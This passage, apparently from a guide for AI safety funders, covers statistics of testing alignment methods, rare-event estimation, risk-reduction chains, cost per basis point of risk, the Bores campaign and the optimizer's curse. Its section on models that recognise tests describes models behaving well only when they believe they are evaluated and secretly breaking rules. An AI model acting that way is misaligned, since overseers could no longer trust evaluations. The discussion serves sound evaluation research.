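n = 7.85 × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₁−p₂)²

trials.

| Rate without the technique | Rate with it | Trials needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | 3% | 44 |
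| 22% | 15% | 480 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 47,000 |

Detecting that a technique has halved the rate of a behaviour takes about ten times as many trials when the rate starts at 0.1% as when it starts at 1%.

The formula also assumes independent trials. A hundred answers to one question are much less informative than one answer to each of a hundred questions. If the funder wants to know whether the *technique* works, she also needs several training runs. When Dubiński and colleagues told their inoculated models to be funny when roleplaying, some never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time, even though their training runs differed only in the random seed.

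### Behaviours too rare to observe

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. Observing one failure at that rate would take about 10 billion hours of testing, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 computers at once would still take 114 years.

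Fixing bugs as they are found doesn't help enough. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from a command and control system whose engineers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures turn up first, and the rest are increasingly hard to find. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Retraining a language model changes its behaviour in many places at once, so developers can't simply count the old version's failure-free trials as evidence about the new one.

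Language models are easier to test than flight computers in one way, because developers can run thousands of copies much faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that takes one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing to reach the same standard if testers could check each input in a tenth of a second. But the tests must also represent real use, as Littlewood and Strigini stress, and nobody has a representative sample of the situations in which an AI could cause a catastrophe.

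Researchers have recently found ways to learn more from each trial. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first showed how much harmful behaviour a test can miss if it samples only one answer per question. They asked five models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when asked once. After 10,000 attempts at each question, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%.

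Instead of sampling 10,000 times, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for having done so. If the altered model q gives answer x, and the original model p would have given it with a different probability, the estimate of the original model's harm rate is

(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where k is the number of answers and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. An answer that the altered model gives a hundred times as often as the original counts for only a hundredth. The method can estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the altered model by repeatedly moving effort to half-finished answers that seem to be heading for trouble.

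These methods estimate how often a given question leads to harm. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted how risky the worst question would be in a large set that nobody had asked yet. They estimated each test question's probability p of producing the bad behaviour and converted it to a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest questions, this score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions, so they fitted a line to the top ten and extended it. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk of the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value.

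Accuracy to within a factor of ten is good for this kind of forecast, but most alignment techniques have a smaller effect than that. Parulekar and Liu (2026) warn in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that estimators can also be biased or return zero in the rarest cases. Jones and colleagues also assume that the test questions come from the same distribution as the real ones, which is reasonable for a model that fails at random but not for one that behaves well whenever it thinks it is being tested.

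### Models that recognise a test

Suppose an untreated model misbehaves 10% of the time, both in tests and in real use. A new technique doesn't change its inclinations but teaches it to recognise 90% of tests, in which it behaves perfectly. Its rate of misbehaviour falls from 10% to 1% in tests but stays at 10% in real use, and the team would report a 90% improvement in good faith.

Models are getting better at recognising tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports figures from the UK AI Security Institute showing that Claude Opus 4.6 identified test settings 45.5% of the time when testers asked it afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the possibility of a test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Searching the transcripts for such remarks would therefore have wrongly suggested that the newer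 model was less aware of being tested.

It's less clear how much models' awareness of being tested changes their behaviour. In some experiments, adding or removing a model's thoughts about being in a test changed how often it secretly broke rules. In others, with openly available reasoning models, the effect was small or absent. The clearest cases come from models that researchers trained to behave differently in tests, which shows that this can happen but not how often it does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator once declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

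More realistic tests help, and OpenAI builds some of its tests from real ChatGPT conversations with the identifying details removed. This works for everyday deception but less well for catastrophic risks. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of these risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't give to models yet. Being given such a task is therefore good evidence to a model that it is being tested.

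### From a test rate to a change in risk

Suppose the training team's method cuts misbehaviour on its test by 90%. Four more things must be true for this to lower the risk of catastrophe. The invented numbers below give the probability that each is true if the earlier ones are.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| The tested behaviour resembles the dangerous one closely enough for the effect to carry over | 40% |
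| The improvement is real and doesn't depend on the model recognising the test | 60% |
| The effect survives further training and greater capability | 40% |
| The developers who matter adopt the method | 50% |

Multiplying them gives 4.8%, and 90% of that is 4.3%. If only half of the baseline risk comes from misbehaviour the method addresses, the expected reduction is about 2.2% of the risk. A baseline risk of 10% would fall by 22 basis points, to about 9.8%.

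This is close to the 20 basis points the funder gave the training method before she allowed for backfire, but it doesn't confirm that guess, because she made up both sets of numbers. If she had put every step at 80%, the result would have been 18% of the risk, and at 20% it would have been less than 0.1%. The steps help her find out where she and the team disagree. The experiments above give evidence about the first three steps, and the disappointing results from OpenAI and from Baines and colleagues are reasons not to put the first and third very high. Adoption is easier to predict. A method that costs little and fits into existing training, as adding a few texts does, has a better chance of being adopted than one that makes the product worse.

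The 90% reduction can also shrink when the model has many opportunities to act badly. If a single bad act is enough for a catastrophe, the relevant measure is the chance that the model commits at least one. With n independent opportunities, each with probability p of a bad act, this chance is 1 − (1−p)ⁿ, the same formula that Butler and Finelli use for a flight computer. The table shows what happens when a technique cuts p from 1% to 0.1%.

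| Opportunities | Chance of at least one bad act, before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 90% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 85% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 37% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Almost none |

A technique that makes a model behave well 99.9% of the time may do little for safety if the model gets thousands of chances to do something irreversible. In practice, though, those chances aren't independent, and people may notice an early failure and step in before a worse one. Making bad acts ten times rarer also gives people more time to step in.

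This affects what she should pay for next. If the training team spent another year improving its test result from 90% to 99%, her estimate would rise only from 2.2% to 2.4% of the risk. Using that year to make the effect twice as likely to survive later training would double her estimate.

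## Estimating how much risk an intervention removes per dollar

The funder's last estimate was that the training method would cut a baseline risk of 10% by 22 basis points. A $10 million grant would therefore cost about $450,000 per basis point. But she hasn't yet accounted for what would have happened without her grant, or asked whether $450,000 is a good price.

She writes out the causal chain from the grant to the lower risk and multiplies the probabilities of its steps, as she did to get the 22. Then she subtracts the risk reduction that would have happened anyway and divides by the marginal cost, which is the extra money needed to get the extra effect.

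### What would have happened anyway

She gives a 30% chance that a big lab would have invented the same method in time. If no lab does, she gives a 40% chance that AI systems doing alignment research will find it before anyone needs it. The grant matters only if neither happens. That has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, and 42% of 22 basis points is about 9. The team's researchers wouldn't have sat idle either. If their other alignment work would have been worth 4 basis points, the grant adds about 5, at $2 million each. (These numbers are as invented as the 22.)

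Research by AI lowers the value of some projects much more than others. Suppose that in 2029 an AI could reproduce three years of the team's work in a week. The grant then only makes the result available sooner, which is worth almost nothing if nobody would have used it before 2029. But people need a method for keeping AIs honest before handing research over to them, so a project to develop one keeps most of its value.

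Which costs count also depends on what would happen without the grant. If the training method also needs $10 million of computing from a second donor, and that donor has already committed the money, the funder can ignore it. If the donor hasn't, the 5 basis points cost $20 million, and two funders who each claim all 5 will count the same benefit twice. As a rough correction, Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, suggests scaling the claimed impact down in proportion to the number of people the result depends on.

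All of these inputs are uncertain, and the uncertainty compounds. Suppose she is 50% sure that the true value of an input lies within a factor q of her best guess, so between 1/q and q times that guess. If the inputs are independent and follow lognormal distributions (bell curves on a logarithmic scale), she can be 50% sure that their product lies within a factor Q, where

ln Q = √[(ln q₁)² + (ln q₂)² + …]

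With four inputs, each uncertain by a factor of 1.3, the product is uncertain by a factor of 1.7. To be 75% confident that one such project beats another, she needs its estimate to be 2.1 times as high. That is manageable. If each input is uncertain by a factor of 3, which seems more realistic for alignment, the product is uncertain by a factor of 9, and one project has to look 22 times as good as the other. (The formula suits costs and small probabilities. It doesn't suit a 60% step, which can't triple.)

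Two projects are easier to compare when they share a step. If the same developers would have to adopt both a training method and the results of generalisation research, uncertainty about adoption affects both estimates equally and cancels out of the comparison.

### A common unit for unlike projects

The chain above ends in basis points of catastrophe risk, but some projects mainly improve the future people get if they avoid catastrophe. Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, wanted a unit that covers both. On his scale, 100 is the expected value of the future, and 0 is its value if the Sun explodes today. Moving from 100 to 101 is a "1% future-improvement".

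Suppose the chance that AI takes over is 40% and a takeover would have no value. Cutting that chance by one percentage point raises the chance of a good outcome from 60% to 61%, a relative improvement of about 1.7%. For someone who puts the chance of takeover at 10%, the same cut raises the chance of a good outcome from 90% to 91%, a relative improvement of only about 1.1%.

Stein-Perlman measures cost-effectiveness in units of a 1% improvement per $5 billion, which he calls 1x. He chose the otherwise arbitrary $5 billion because it puts many decent opportunities between 1x and 20x by his estimates. With his 40% figure, a 1% improvement equals 60 basis points of takeover risk, so 1x corresponds to about $83 million per basis point.

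In one example, AI safety nonprofits spend $1 billion a year. A year of their work lowers the chance of takeover by 0.8 percentage points and makes the future 0.6% better if there is no takeover, which comes to about 2% altogether. Another $10 million would expand their budget by 1% but their value by only 0.1%, because the best people and projects already have money. So the extra money achieves

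2% × 0.1% ÷ $10 million = 1% per $5 billion

which is 1x. His other main example is the campaign of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress on AI safety. If a win is worth a 0.25% improvement and another $1 million raises the chance of one by 6 percentage points, the money achieves

0.25% × 6% ÷ $1 million = 75% per $5 billion

or 75x, equivalent to about $1.1 million per basis point.

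These numbers are illustrations, not recommendations. Stein-Perlman warns that some are his real beliefs and others are arbitrary placeholders, but he doesn't say which, so it is safest to treat every input as a placeholder, including the 0.8 points, the 0.1% and the 0.25%. He thinks he is good at this kind of estimate and most people aren't. His real calculations depend mostly on settled views about how much various intermediate goals are worth, which he can't publish. One reader replied that everyone else has to take his word for it. That's a serious limitation, because people disagree about such conversions. In an earlier experiment, six people compared pieces of research in pairs, and their valuations were far apart and often inconsistent with their own other answers.

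### The average dollar and the next one

The nonprofits in this example achieve an average risk reduction of 2% per $1 billion, or 10x, but their next dollar achieves only 1x. A funder who used that average to predict the effect of her own donation would overestimate it tenfold.

Stein-Perlman thinks average cost-effectiveness is generally 1.5 to 50 times marginal cost-effectiveness, and he knows no good rule for converting one to the other. This undermines his own comparison in a third example, a $50 million political fund for AI safety, because the fund's 5x is an average over the whole $50 million. If his range applies to the fund, the last dollar could be worth anywhere from 0.1x to 3.3x, so the fund might be a better or a worse use of another dollar than the nonprofits.

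The kind of money also matters. An individual could give Bores's campaign at most $7,000, half of it usable only after he had won the primary, so the funder couldn't have spent her $10 million at 75x. Stein-Perlman uses different bars for small political donations and large grants to nonprofits because money for the former is much scarcer.

### Starting from the whole field

Sempere instead prefers to work from the top down, guessing what the whole AI safety community has achieved and dividing by what it cost. To value one researcher from the bottom up, he says, he would have to multiply several small probabilities into a number too small to have any intuition about. He published his thresholds in July 2026 but had written them some years earlier, on commission from the charity evaluator SoGive.

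He assumes that the community has lowered existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction) by between 0.01% and 2%. The community has 300 to 10,000 people, who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and have worked for 3 to 7 years on average. He estimates a price of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk removed.

The top of that range is nearly 700 times the bottom, and some inputs contribute more to its width than others. If each input is lognormal and his ranges are 90% intervals, the formula for combining uncertainties gives $2.3 million to $1.45 billion, close to his result. The formula also shows how much narrower the range would be if one input were known for certain.

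| Input | High end divided by low end | Width of the price range if this input were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the field has removed | 200 | 40-fold |
| Number of people | 33 | 230-fold |
| Years worked | 2.3 | 600-fold |
| Cost per person | 2.1 | 610-fold |

Two-thirds of the spread (measured as variance on a log scale) comes from the first row, the size of the risk reduction, so better data on salaries would do little to narrow the estimate. Sempere's argument for that row is short. He says the reduction isn't completely insignificant and is definitely below 5%, so 2% seemed a reasonable upper bound. The top-down method still depends on a hard guess, but it puts that guess in one place, where people can see it and dispute it. SoGive did dispute it, suspecting that the field might have removed more risk than this with fewer people and shorter careers, though at a higher cost per person.

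Sempere counts only the good the community has done, not any harm. His figure is also an average. He argues that MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, probably does at least as well as the average because it selects talented people. He may be right, but if the usual gap between average and marginal cost-effectiveness applies, his median price of $27 million rises to between $40 million and $1.3 billion for additional spending.

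Expected value depends on how much good each dollar does, so a funder should average the basis points of risk removed per dollar. If she needs a price, she can convert that average at the end. Averaging the prices directly lets a few extreme results dominate. Sempere's simulated prices have a median of $27 million per basis point but a mean of $94 billion, because the field achieves almost nothing in a few of the simulations, and dividing the spending by a tiny reduction in risk gives an enormous price. Averaging basis points per dollar instead gives 0.136 basis points per $1 million, or $7.4 million per basis point.

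### Returns per doubling

A third method estimates how much risk would fall as the field grows from its current size. It arose from a correction to a public estimate of the value of an alignment career, which gave the whole community a 10% chance of averting a disaster and divided that by the number of researchers. A commenter pointed out that this gives the average contribution rather than that of one more researcher, since 500 people would surely have more than half the chance that 1,000 would. He suggested assuming that each doubling of the field's cumulative effort removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, perhaps 5% to 10%. This is the Pareto case from the discussion of units, with an estimated rate.

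If the share is r and the field has spent E dollars so far, another c dollars removes this fraction of the risk:

1 − (1 − r)^log₂(1 + c/E)

Suppose the field has spent $4 billion. Another $10 million is 0.0036 of a doubling. At 5% per doubling it removes about 0.018% of the risk, or 0.18 basis points from a baseline of 10%. That costs $54 million per basis point, and other assumptions give these prices:

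| Baseline risk | 5% per doubling | 10% per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $270 million | $132 million |
| 10% | $54 million | $26 million |
| 50% | $11 million | $5 million |

This is a useful check on the funder's first estimate. She expected the training method to remove 5 basis points of risk for $10 million, nearly thirty times what an ordinary $10 million would achieve at 5% per doubling. The team may be that good, since research teams differ a lot, but she should be able to explain why. If she can't, she was probably too optimistic at several steps of the chain.

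The same assumption explains why average value exceeds marginal value. If total spending in the field has doubled ten times and each doubling removed 5% of the remaining risk, the average dollar spent so far has removed about nine times as much risk as the next dollar will.

No experiment supports the 5% or the 10%. Another commenter doubted that the returns follow any smooth curve, because an organisation of a hundred brilliant researchers could solve alignment even if one working alone might not. At 5% per doubling, though, making the field a hundred times bigger removes only about 30% of the risk. The method works best for small additions to a field that is already large, where nobody expects a sudden jump.

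An error in the baseline risk changes the final estimate in proportion. A student who built a public calculator using this method in 2026 used a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe and attributed it to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group wrote in to say that its actual estimate was 25%. Correcting the figure made alignment careers look about 33 times as valuable, with the rest of the model unchanged.

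### What a basis point should cost

A funder who has seen prices from $2 million to hundreds of millions still needs a way to judge which are good. Sempere derives two limits from first principles. The ambitious one assumes that everyone trying to reduce existential risk spends all the money available for it, $3 billion to $15 billion, and eliminates a total risk of 7% to 30%. That would be a good outcome and would cost $5.4 million per basis point on average, so a funder should be eager to fund an intervention at that price. The price she should be eager to pay scales with the money available, so if one triples, the other does too.

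For the other limit, Sempere imagines the biggest project humanity could plausibly manage, with 10 million to 100 million people working for 5 to 50 years, and supposes that it reduces the risk from 100% to zero. This costs about $3 billion per basis point. An intervention that costs more per basis point couldn't solve the problem even with humanity's maximum effort, so he would reject it without further study. He also collects figures that other people have proposed.

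| Source of the figure | Price per basis point | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Sempere, fund eagerly | $4.2 million (median) | All the money removes all the risk |
| Sempere, ordinary AI safety research | $27 million (median) | The field's average |
| Linch, a forum user | $100 million to $1 billion | Gut feeling about available grants |
| Sempere, reject | $3.2 billion (median) | The most humanity could do |
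| Khorton, a forum user | $3.5 billion | The cost of saving lives elsewhere |
| Open Philanthropy, a large funder | $20 billion | Beating global health grants |
| Sempere, in an earlier answer | Over $70 billion | The cost of saving lives elsewhere |

He also cites the default settings of a model by the research group Rethink Priorities, in which spending $8 billion to $20 billion reduces risk by 0.6%. He converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, but 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the range should be $133 million to $333 million.

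The figures differ by more than a factor of ten thousand, largely because they measure different things. Khorton's can be reconstructed from what charities spend to save a life. One basis point of extinction risk is 800,000 present lives in expectation, and charities can save a life for around $4,500, which gives about $3.6 billion. Below that price per basis point, reducing existential risk is a better buy than malaria nets, but the figure doesn't show what a funder who has already decided to work on AI should pay.

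Sempere explains the difference with headphones. A good pair is worth at least $6,000 to him in concentration and peace of mind, and he would pay that if he had to. But he can buy an excellent pair for under $500, so paying $6,000 would be foolish. Similarly, a project that costs $3 billion per basis point of risk removed might save lives more cheaply than nets do, but it would still be a terrible grant if another team could remove a hundred basis points for the same money, at $30 million each. Sempere suspects that confusion over this has inflated the valuations of many projects aimed at the long-term future, which the table makes plausible.

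The value of a life sets an upper limit on what the funder should pay, but the actual price depends on what else she could fund. At $2 million per basis point, the training method would cost less than every figure in the table. This is more likely to mean that her estimate is too optimistic than that every other funder has missed a bargain. The next section discusses how much to correct for this.

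### The Bores campaign

Few people publish a full estimate before an event and then revise it in public, but Neyman (2026) did so in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*. In October 2025, he had recommended donating to Bores, calling it among the most cost-effective opportunities he had ever come across. Bores had championed New York's RAISE Act, a law on the risks of advanced AI, and was running in the Democratic primary for a safe seat in Manhattan.

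In his October estimate, Neyman expected about 90,000 votes and put the chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 at 1.6%. At $300 per extra vote, $300,000 would add 1,000 votes and raise Bores's chance of winning by 1.6 percentage points, which is about $190,000 per point. Neyman counted early money as 2 to 2.5 times as valuable because it also attracts endorsements, then took off about 10% because a well-funded Bores would provoke more spending by his opponents. These adjustments brought the cost per percentage point to $85,000 for money given on launch day and $105,000 for money given later in 2025. If a win lowered existential risk by 1 in 5,000, or 2 basis points, the cost would be $4 million to $5 million per basis point.

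Neyman's estimate of 2 basis points is lower than Stein-Perlman's, whose 0.25% improvement is equivalent to 15 basis points at his 40% chance of takeover. Replacing Stein-Perlman's 15 with Neyman's 2 lowers the 75x to 10x without changing any assumptions about the election.

Dickens (2025), in *Epistemic Spot Check*, rebuilt the election part of the model a few weeks later. He found its structure very reasonable, but replaced most of Neyman's single numbers with ranges. For donations made after launch day, Neyman's 50% interval was roughly $49,000 to $210,000 per percentage point, while Dickens got $36,000 to $380,000. By far the most important input was the cost of a vote, for which his 50% interval spanned a factor of ten. In a quick search, he had found one study of elections in the 1990s that implied $145 per vote, and a randomised trial of campaign mailings that implied an implausibly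 low cost. He thought another five to ten hours of reading would improve the estimate.

Dickens also pointed out that the model stops at the election, so the estimate was checked only up to that point, where checking was easier. He left how a member of Congress changes the law, and how the law changes the risk, as "a good question for another day".

By late April 2026, Neyman had changed several inputs.

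| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Bores wins | 20% | 30% |
| Extra votes from $3,500 | About 12 | About 5 |
| Cost of one percentage point | $85,000 to $105,000 | About $320,000 |
| Price per basis point, if a win is worth 2 | $4 million to $5 million | About $16 million |

The last two April figures follow from his statement that $3,500 bought a little over 0.01% and from the adjustments he lists. The race had stayed close, which made each vote about 1.5 times as valuable. But so much money had come in that another dollar bought far fewer votes, which cut the value of a donation by a factor of about 2.5. The early-money bonus had also expired, as he had expected.

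Neyman now thought a win would be worth more than he had said in October, though he put no number on it. Bores had become the main target of Leading the Future, a super PAC with backing from the AI industry. (A super PAC can spend without limit on elections but can't coordinate with candidates.) Neyman thought the attacks had helped Bores by getting him favourable coverage. He believed the super PAC wanted to take credit for Bores's likely defeat to scare other politicians away from AI safety, so a win would make those politicians bolder. Even at the higher price, he considered the campaign substantially better than any other donation then available for making AI go well.

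Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Groups that favour AI safety, including one backed by Anthropic, had spent $19 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future had spent $8 million opposing him. Gothamist's *Micah Lasher wins primary for high profile Manhattan congressional seat* puts total outside spending at more than $39 million, including $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg in support of Lasher.

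Bores's defeat is weak evidence about the quality of Neyman's forecast, which gave Bores a 70% chance of losing. In November, a prediction market had given Bores only about a 10% chance of winning. The result favours the market's estimate over Neyman's later estimate of 30%, but only by odds of 9 to 7.

The result also does not test the cost of a vote, because we can't observe the same primary without the money. It does show that scaling up a marginal estimate can be badly misleading. At October's $105,000 per percentage point, $19 million would have raised Bores's chances by an impossible 181 points. Neyman had warned against scaling up the estimate this way, and had also valued super PAC money at about a quarter as much as early donations. Even so, the spending supports his April view that the campaign was well into diminishing returns.

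AI-related super PACs have spent money in 35 elections, and someone could try to estimate the cost of a vote from those. But simply comparing spending with election results would be misleading. A former Google policy executive told Rogelberg that the groups mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway.

Because Bores lost, the value of a win remains untested, but Lasher's pledge after winning to pursue the same agenda on AI regulation bears on the counterfactual. If Lasher would do half as much for AI safety as Bores would have done, electing Bores would have been worth only half of what Bores would have achieved in office. The pledge doesn't show that Lasher will put AI safety first, as Neyman argued Bores would. Still, a donor has to subtract the rival's likely record from the candidate's, just as the funder accounted for the chance that the lab would have invented the training method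 anyway.

It is also too early to say whether the defeat scared other politicians. As Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes, the result isn't a sign that future candidates will avoid supporting AI safety. If they do, the $19 million that made the race prominent may have made the loss more damaging.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Sometimes it is most useful to estimate an intermediate effect, such as a delay in dangerous capabilities, rather than the change in the risk of catastrophe. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project used their model of AI progress to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though they think the model slightly underestimates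 the effect.

The 42 days shrink to two or three partly because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The modeled delay is much longer for a waiting period, which a company must observe before using a new model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. If that policy stayed in place throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay them by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These figures are all medians of wide distributions.

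Days of delay are a good intermediate unit. People who disagree about the risk of catastrophe can still use them to compare a six-week pause with a 14-day wait, and anyone who dislikes the result can challenge the model's assumptions about research speed. To convert days into risk, the funder also needs to estimate how much a delay would lower the risk. Suppose she thinks a full extra year would lower it by 5 percentage points and that each day contributes equally. Two to three days would then lower it by 3 to 4 basis points. If most of the year's benefit came from one breakthrough in the tenth month, those two to three days might not lower the risk at all.

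But Amodei's main reasons for the delay were security and alignment, not slowing AI down. If the six weeks make the model's weights much harder to steal, that could be worth more than the postponement, and the figure of 2 to 3 days doesn't include that benefit.

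## Discounting estimates that are noisy, selected or built on tiny probabilities

The funder estimated that the training method would reduce risk at a cost of $2 million per basis point, which is cheaper than every benchmark she could find. Before she pays, she needs to know how wrong such estimates usually are. Nobody can compare them with the true reduction in risk, but she can check whether different people give similar estimates and whether each person's own estimates are consistent.

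### How far people disagree

In *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers from the effective altruism (EA) movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, to value 15 pieces of writing. These ranged from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, which founded information theory. Each researcher used an app to compare two works at a time, estimating how many times as valuable one was as the other.

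The researchers ranked the works in roughly the same order but disagreed widely about their relative value. One judged the best work to be about 130,000 times as valuable as the worst, while another put the ratio at about 4 trillion.

The researchers also contradicted themselves. One said a work was 33 times as valuable as another when he compared them directly, but his answers implied a ratio of 400 when Sempere multiplied them along a chain of comparisons. Another researcher took particular care to be consistent, but still valued one pair at 10 to 1 through one set of comparisons and 50,000 to 1 through another. The researchers had spent only an hour or two on the task, and more time might have helped.

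The researcher with the widest range thought it was easy to justify. He wrote that, compared with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a short wiki entry has 100,000 times fewer readers, deals with an issue a thousand times less important and contains a thousandth as many new ideas. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 100 billion. He may be right, but an error in any of the three numbers changes the result by the same factor.

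Later that year Sempere tried the same thing with grants. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), five researchers valued nine grants by two methods, giving a 90% interval each time. One method used the app, and in the other they compared each grant with a reference grant, and the reference grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work. In 19 of the 45 cases, a researcher's two intervals for the same grant didn't overlap.

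If two intervals don't overlap, at least one must miss the true value. A good 90% interval misses 10% of the time, so at most 20% of pairs should fail to overlap. In fact 42% did, so the researchers were much less sure of their views than their intervals implied.

After an hour's discussion, the participants' estimates mostly agreed. Sempere counts this as a weak sign of accuracy, since they may have learned from each other or just deferred to the most confident person. He had also sent everyone the same briefing, which included some of his own opinions.

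Sempere then tried a causal chain for one of the grantees, GovAI, a research group on AI governance that was at Oxford at the time. He gave a 12% chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence before 2030, a 30% chance that it would then be in Britain, and a 90% chance that DeepMind would then build it. He guessed that GovAI had raised the chance of this going well from 50% to 55%. He got 8.1 basis points. When he used ranges instead of single numbers, he got 52, and he remarked that a difference of about ten times shouldn't surprise anyone.

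Both results contain slips, though. His single numbers actually multiply to 16 basis points, and his ranges give about 5. One reader also objected that the chain left out GovAI's main contribution, building up the field. The funder's spreadsheet could easily contain both kinds of mistake, and wider ranges on her inputs wouldn't reveal either.

### How errors multiply

The funder's formula for combining uncertainties assumes that errors are independent and so partly cancel. Under that assumption, multiplying four inputs that are each uncertain by a factor of 3 gives a product uncertain by a factor of only 9. But the errors in one person's estimate are often correlated. A team that believes in its method will probably be too optimistic about whether it works, whether it lasts and whether developers adopt it. If all four inputs are off by a factor of 3 in the same direction, the product is off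 by a factor of 81.

### The optimizer's curse

Even if her estimates are right on average, the estimate for the project she picks will probably be too high. She picks the project with the highest estimate, which may be the highest because the project is good or because the error happened to be in its favour. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and showed that it occurs even when the individual estimates are unbiased.

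In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero. The estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them land within 1 of the truth. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option should expect it to fall 0.85 short of its estimate.

The effect is weaker when the options differ in true value, because the best one then tends to have the highest estimate. If each option is better than the next by 1, the expected disappointment falls to 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22, but Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction traced that figure to an error in their simulation.

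For charity estimates, it makes more sense to measure errors as factors. This table gives the typical overestimate for the project that looks best when the funder compares several equally good ones.

| Projects compared | Typical error a factor of 3 | Typical error a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 times too high | 7 times too high |
| 10 | 5 times too high | 35 times too high |
| 100 | 16 times too high | 320 times too high |

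She is considering only three teams, but if an adviser picked them from a hundred applicants, she should look at the bottom row.

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the optimizer isn't making bad decisions. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the project that looks best is still the best bet, but the optimizer should expect less from it than estimated. Choosing the project with the highest estimate goes wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others.

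In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated choosing between 15 well-studied charities and 15 speculative ones. Both groups were equally good on average, but the estimates for the speculative charities had errors four times as large. Picking the charity with the highest estimate meant picking a speculative one 93% of the time, and that choice was usually wrong. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives.

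All alignment projects are speculative by that standard, but some more than others. Valuing a training method with a measured effect on a model's behaviour takes fewer guesses than valuing a theory of generalisation that nobody has written yet. If the theory scores higher in her spreadsheet, that may only be because its estimate had more room for error.

### Shrinking an estimate towards the average

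Smith and Winkler propose correcting each estimate by combining it with a prior, which is what someone would expect of a project before seeing the estimate. A website that ranks beers does a simple version of this by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to each beer's real reviews. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88.

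The funder has no reviews to count, so she has to compare two spreads, one for how much projects really differ and one for how far estimates of them tend to be off. On a log scale, the weight on the estimate is

w = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

and if the typical project is worth 1x, an estimate of V becomes V^w.

Suppose the true values of opportunities centre on 1x, with a standard deviation of a factor of 3, so about two-thirds of them lie between 0.33x and 3x. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of a factor of 10, then w = 1 / (1 + (ln 10 / ln 3)²) = 0.185. The 75x in Stein-Perlman's illustration about the Bores campaign then shrinks to 75^0.185, or about 2.2x.

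| Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value if true values vary by a factor of 3 | Adjusted value if they vary by a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (four inputs at 1.3) | 18x | 48x |
| 3 | 8.7x | 34x |
| 10 | 2.2x | 8.7x |
| 26 (four inputs at 3) | 1.6x | 4.2x |

(The inputs in brackets are 50% ranges, as in the formula for combining uncertainties, and a 50% range is narrower than a standard deviation. The adjusted values are medians. Because the distribution is lopsided, the 2.2x has an expected value of 3.6x, but an ordinary 1x opportunity also has an expected value of 1.8x, so the project is still only about twice as good as an ordinary one.)

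The adjustment can reverse a ranking. An estimate of 10x with an error of a factor of 3 shrinks to 3.2x, more than the 2.2x left after adjusting the 75x estimate. Dividing every estimate by ten would leave the ranking unchanged.

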